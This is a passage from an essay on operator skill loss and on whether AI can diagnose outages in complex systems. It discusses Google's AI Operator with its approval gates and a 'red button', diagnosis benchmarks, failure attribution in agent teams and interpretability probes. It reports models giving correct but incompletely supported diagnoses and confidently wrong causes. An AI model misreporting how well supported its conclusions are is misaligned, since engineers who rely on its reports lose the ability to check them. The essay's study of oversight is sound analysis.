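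New operators would need a different trial. One group would learn to run a plant by hand before supervising it, and another would only ever supervise. After two years, both groups would run a simulated plant without automation, and instructors would count the hours of practice each person needed to reach a safe standard. If the second group needed only a few more weeks of practice, never having learned to run a plant by hand would be a manageable problem.

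Regular drills would show how much a plant's staff depend on automation. Once a year, they could run the plant by hand for a day and record how much of its normal output they could maintain safely. If they managed 90 per cent ten years ago and 40 per cent now, the managers could estimate how much longer they will be able to return to manual operation.

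## Can AI explain systems that people no longer understand?

Drills and training help people keep the ability to run a system by hand. Engineers at Google doubt that this is worth the effort for much of their own work in site reliability engineering (SRE), the company's name for keeping its services running. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, calls it counterproductive to preserve manual skills that cannot keep up with the size of the system. The engineers want AI to read the system while people set limits on what the AI does. If this succeeds, the argument that controls can backfire matters much less, because operators who can't follow the controls could ask AI to explain them.

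### Google's AI Operator

Companies aim to use AI to produce up to four times as many code changes as before, but reviewers can't read four times as much code. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect tired reviewers to start approving changes without really checking them. More changes also make each one harder to undo. If dozens of changes have followed a bad release, going back to the version before it may also remove a security fix.

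Google has built a program called AI Operator that responds to alerts before any engineer does:

1. It runs several investigations in parallel, guided by examples of how experts handled similar incidents.
2. It settles on a likely cause and picks a remedy, such as moving traffic away from a group of machines.
3. In minor incidents, it applies the remedy without asking. For critical operations, an engineer has to approve it first.
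4. It waits to see whether the alert clears, and investigates again if it doesn't.
5. If it can't find the cause, or the remedy would exceed its limits, it calls an engineer and hands over a record of its investigation.

AI Operator can make changes only through a separate control program. For each request, this program confirms that an incident is open, looks for conflicting actions, checks for enough spare capacity and does a dry run to predict the effect. If the risk looks high, it holds the request until an engineer approves it. Engineers can also pause all the AI agents' actions at once with a "red button". A similar capacity check could have helped in the AWS outage, when an automatic failover removed healthy machines.

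Most of the reported results are for tools that advise people. In a trial comparing incidents with and without the tool, AI suggestions about the likely cause cut the average time to mitigate an incident by 10 per cent. Dashboards that AI assembles for each incident cut it by about 44 per cent for the incidents they support. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't describe a similar trial for the dashboards, and teams may have built them first for the faults they understood best. AI Operator has handled thousands of incidents, but the researchers don't report how often it was right.

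Another Google tool, Detectr, is clearer evidence that AI can make a system more legible. It groups complaints from social media, forums and customer support to find outages that ordinary monitoring has missed. No engineer could read all those complaints in time. Because they come from the people the outage affects, they can reveal faults that no one foresaw.

### How often AI finds the cause

Researchers test AI diagnosis by planting faults in trial systems and asking a model to find them. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used 754 faults in two applications, an online shop and a train-ticket service. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, identified both the faulty component and the type of fault in 68 per cent of cases in each application. On the ticket service, it solved 88 per cent of the easy cases, 89 per cent of the medium ones and none of the hard ones.

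Wang and colleagues also recorded whether the model had collected the evidence for its answer. In one of their examples, a service sends traffic only to programs that carry two particular labels, and the programs lack one of them. Confirming this requires reading the service's rule and then the programs' labels, but a model can skip the second check and still give the right answer. In the online shop, GPT-5 gave correct but incompletely supported diagnoses in 33 per cent of all cases, nearly half of those it got right. An engineer given such a diagnosis has to finish the investigation to know whether it is correct.

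Newer models do better, at least on a different set of cases. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 90 failures from eight public datasets. Each method received the system's records and a list of its components, and had to name the component at fault.

| Method | First answer correct |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 5.5% |
| Statistical and causal methods without a language model | 6–39% |
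| Published AI agents that follow a partly fixed procedure | 16–53% |
| Mid-tier models with no fixed procedure | 65–77% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol with no fixed procedure, best run | 88.9% |

The best run took less than five minutes and cost about 26 cents per case. Bi and colleagues could not afford to test the strongest models available, which might have scored higher.

One case shows why the fixed procedures did badly. In an online shop, the program that tracks stock became unreachable because a routing setting no longer matched any running copy of it. The stock program stopped receiving requests but reported no errors, while the shopping cart reported errors because it could not reach the stock program. Two of the statistical methods looked for readings that rise, so they ranked the collapse in requests to the stock program second to last among 373 readings. One agent followed a procedure with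 no step for reading logs, and blamed the cart. A model that wrote its own queries also started with the cart, but it searched the logs, found that the stock program was refusing connections, and then confirmed that requests to it had fallen from about 1,450 a minute to none. Like Scott's rulebooks, the fixed procedure failed on a case slightly different from those it was written for.

The 89 per cent applies to a favourable selection of failures. Bi and colleagues screened 542 cases and rejected 194, including those with several faults and those whose records showed no trace of the fault. These exclusions make the marking fair, but Perrow's accidents consist of several faults that interact. The AWS outage would probably have been excluded because it combined a race condition, a stuck queue and misleading health checks.

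Scores are lower when a model has to find everything that contributed to a failure. IBM and the testing firm Artificial Analysis set this task using Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines. Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA* (2026) reports that every leading model scored below 50 per cent when the test launched in May 2026. By late November, the best score on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, *ITBench-AA Benchmark*, was 56.2 per cent.

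### Finding the agent that failed

Companies now also use AI agents that divide a job among themselves. When the final answer is wrong, somebody has to work out which agent made the decisive mistake, and at which step. The records in *Who&When*, a 2025 benchmark for this task, contain only what each agent wrote, not the instructions and messages it received.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the missing information matters, using 220 failed runs. An AI investigator given output-only records, like those of the 2025 benchmark, found the step that caused the failure in 17 per cent of cases. With full records, it found the step in 30 per cent and the agent responsible in 66 per cent. Letting it rerun the system from a suspect step, to test what would have happened otherwise, raised the figure for steps to 33 per cent. Like human operators, the investigator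 failed partly because it lacked the right information.

People find this hard too. The experts who labelled the runs scored 0.64 for agreement on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Part of the difficulty is that the question can have more than one reasonable answer. If one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent misses it, Chen and colleagues blame the fact-checking agent, but someone else could reasonably blame the first.

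The latest models do better on the original benchmark. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* that the best model found the right step in 52 per cent of short runs, which average nine steps. The best result on long runs, which average 29 steps, was 39 per cent. The percentages imply that they tested only 28 long runs, so 39 per cent is 11 correct answers, and small differences between models mean little.

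These scores are well below the best ones for ordinary software, although the tasks differ too much for an exact comparison. A log records a refused connection, but an agent that misunderstands its instructions may leave only a confident paragraph with no sign of the mistake. If companies replace ordinary programs with agents, they may be moving work from systems that AI can explain fairly well to systems that it explains badly.

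According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents succeeded in 79 per cent of its research tasks that involved monitoring the training of a model, but in only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. This is encouraging for the idea of using AI to read complex systems, since the agents were much better at watching a system than at building one. But TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

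### What a wrong diagnosis costs

Engineers who use these tools during outages report similarly mixed results. In *AI Agents for Incident Investigation*, a conference talk about real on-call work, Budichenko (2026) says that agents help by gathering context, connecting signals and suggesting fixes, but that they sometimes give bad advice or waste time.

Bad advice from an AI can be worse than no advice. In a discussion reported in InfoQ's *AI Is Transforming Incident Response*, incident specialists cited research in which people did much better with a correct AI diagnosis than without AI, and much worse with an incorrect one. Simkute and colleagues reviewed research in which air traffic controllers had the same trouble with an unreliable warning aid.

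Average accuracy can therefore hide a serious problem. Suppose a correct diagnosis saves engineers 20 minutes, and a wrong one costs them 60 because they pursue the wrong cause. The AI then has to be right more than 75 per cent of the time to save any time overall. Suppose also that a company has 80 ordinary incidents a year and 20 hard ones:

| | Incidents | AI correct | Average effect on each incident | Total effect |
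|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80 | 95% | 16 minutes shorter | 1,280 minutes saved |
| Hard | 20 | 10% | 52 minutes longer | 1,040 minutes lost |
| All | 100 | 78% | 2.4 minutes shorter | 240 minutes saved |

The company's average improves, but the incidents most likely to become disasters last almost an hour longer. These numbers are invented, but GPT-5's results on the ticket service showed the same pattern. If the AI reported that it could not diagnose the hard faults, the company would keep the whole saving of 1,280 minutes. AI Operator is supposed to hand over such cases. Google could make its evidence much stronger by publishing how often AI Operator hands over a fault it cannot diagnose, and how often it confidently gives the wrong cause.

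Engineers may also get worse at catching wrong diagnoses. The specialists in InfoQ's report expect AI to handle routine incidents, which leaves engineers with less practice and the strangest incidents. They recommend simulations and chaos engineering to maintain skills that Papapanagiotou and colleagues would let lapse.

### A reader that is hard to read

An AI used to explain a system's controls is itself another control. In Google's account, AI Operator acts, the control program restrains it, and a second AI grades its work. When AI Operator fails, the second AI can file a bug report with a plan for improving it. An engineer who finds that traffic has moved now has to consider whether a fault, a colleague, AI Operator or the control program moved it. Stored records help, as long as they survive an outage. In October 2025, AWS lost some of its internal tools when DynamoDB failed, and an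 AI running on a failing cloud could become unavailable in the same way.

The newest layer is also opaque in a different way from older software. Wood and Rebera (2026) distinguish two kinds of opacity in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*. A system is opaque in practice if a competent person could trace its workings but there are too many to get through. It is opaque in principle if nobody is in a position to understand it, for example because nobody can tell what its internal parts represent. They argue that large machine-learning systems are opaque in both ways, and that developers may retrain a model before anyone has finished reviewing the last version.

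Parameswaran described systems that become unreadable through years of patches. Somebody once understood the first version of such a system, and each patch had a reason, even if nobody wrote it down. A learned model has no readable first version, because training sets its millions or billions of internal numbers and no engineer chooses them individually. Retraining can also make an operator's experience out of date. Parameswaran's option traders could correct a crude formula because its mistakes stayed the same for years, but an engineer who has learned where this month's model goes wrong may have to start again with the next one.

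Stronger models at least seem more consistent. Bi and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on the same cases three times. There were about a third of the cases that the weaker model solved in some attempts but not others. For the stronger model, the share was 7 or 8 per cent.

A defender of AI diagnosis could also reply that nobody understands a colleague's brain either, so people judge colleagues by their record and the evidence they can produce. In the online shop, an engineer could confirm the diagnosis in a minute by looking up the refused connections, even without knowing what led the model to search for them. This argument works well when the evidence is complete and easy to check. It works less well when several faults interact, because checking the explanation may take nearly as long as finding it.

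Wood and Rebera, who write mainly about the military, accept that a machine may sometimes be the right supervisor for another machine. But they argue that people can respond to things in a situation that nobody could write down as rules, and that machines therefore can't respond to them. The conclusion about machines doesn't follow, because engineers use machine learning largely for tasks that nobody can reduce to rules, such as recognising a face. Their point about responsibility is stronger, since a company cannot hold a model to account for a bad decision.

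### What interpretability offers an operator

Interpretability researchers try to find out what happens inside a learned model. One of their simplest tools is the linear probe, which Zheng and colleagues used to look for the failing step in a group of agents' work:

1. They ran each transcript through a model and recorded a list of internal numbers, *x*, at the end of every step.
2. They labelled each step in the training transcripts as the failing one or not.
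3. They fitted weights *w* and a constant *b* so that the score *w·x + b* was high for failing steps and low for others.
4. For a new transcript, they picked the step with the highest score.

The probes did much better than the models' own answers. When Zheng and colleagues asked Qwen 7B, a small model, to find the failing step, it named the right one in at most 14 per cent of short runs, while a probe of its internal numbers found it in 48 per cent. In long runs the figures were 7 and 29 per cent. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models contain information that doesn't appear in their answers. They then strengthened the connection between the parts of the model that attend to the failing step and the parts that write the answer, which raised Qwen 7B's score to 30 per cent in short runs and 11 per cent in long ones.

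Some of the gap may arise because the probe learned from labelled failures and the model that answered questions did not. If failing steps tend to come early in a run, for instance, the probe could learn that pattern and gain several points without detecting anything deeper about what went wrong.

A probe like this could help an operator find the step to read first. It needs access to the model's internal numbers, which companies that rent a closed model don't have, and labelled examples of failures similar to the new one. In Reason's terms, it helps operators a little to know what is happening, but not to understand what the system can do, because a score for past steps doesn't predict how the model will behave in a new situation.

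### Checking without understanding

People can sometimes rely on work they don't understand if a machine can check it. A proof checker is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. An AI can write a proof too long for anyone to read. If the checker works correctly and accepts the proof, the theorem is true, and people have to understand only the statement of the theorem.

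Engineers can check control software in a similar way. The pump in the underpass has a three-minute delay, a ten-minute rest and a rule that cancels both at 2.8 metres. If the software tracks the water level in whole centimetres from 0 to 300, each delay in whole minutes, and whether the pump is on, there are 301 × 4 × 11 × 2 = 26,488 combinations. A computer can check them all in about a second and confirm that the software switches the pump on whenever the level reads 2.8 metres or more. An attendant can rely on that result without knowing how the delays interact. The check also covers sequences of events that nobody thought to test, like the one that upset Malaysia Airlines Flight 124.

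The sentence that engineers check is called the specification, and the guarantee covers only what it states. "Reads 2.8 metres" refers to the sensor's reading, which may be wrong because the sensor is stuck. "Switches on" refers to the command, but the pump's motor may have burnt out. The valve light at Three Mile Island likewise showed only the command sent to the valve. The specification also doesn't require the pump ever to stop, so software that ran it continuously until it broke would pass. Engineers can add a clause for each problem they think of, but a specification with two hundred clauses is about as hard to understand as the program.

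The best specifications describe an outcome. If AWS's engineers had required that DynamoDB's main address never be empty, a checker that tried every possible order of events could have found the race between the two enactors. The engineers would not have needed to foresee the race, only to allow for a long delay in an enactor. The water balance on an ecological display can likewise reveal a fault that nobody foresaw. At Knight Capital, even a perfect proof about the new code would not have helped, because the technician never copied that code to the eighth server.

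Papapanagiotou and colleagues want engineers to move in this direction by reviewing designs, intentions and policies instead of individual lines of code. This gives weaker assurance than a proof, because AI helps to write the specifications and ordinary tests cover only a sample of what the software can do. Google separates the agent that writes the code from the one that writes the tests so that they don't share blind spots. But if both agents use the same model, they may still misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way.

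Bainbridge's operator could judge the computer's decisions only by whether they looked acceptable. A formal check supplies a standard that engineers can apply before the software runs, when nobody is in a hurry. During an incident, Google's control program can similarly block a request to move traffic to a site without enough spare capacity, whatever reasoning led to the request.

Nobody knows how to write a specification for "this is the real cause of the outage". Fixed checks can limit what AI Operator does, but someone still has to judge its diagnosis. An engineer who has to approve a remedy for a critical service at three in the morning is in much the same position as Bainbridge's operator, unless the evidence can be checked quickly. Writing good limits also takes experience. The engineers who chose 2.8 metres knew the pit, the motor and the cloudburst that had flooded the road, and engineers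 at Google learned much of what they know about their systems from the kinds of incident that AI Operator now handles.
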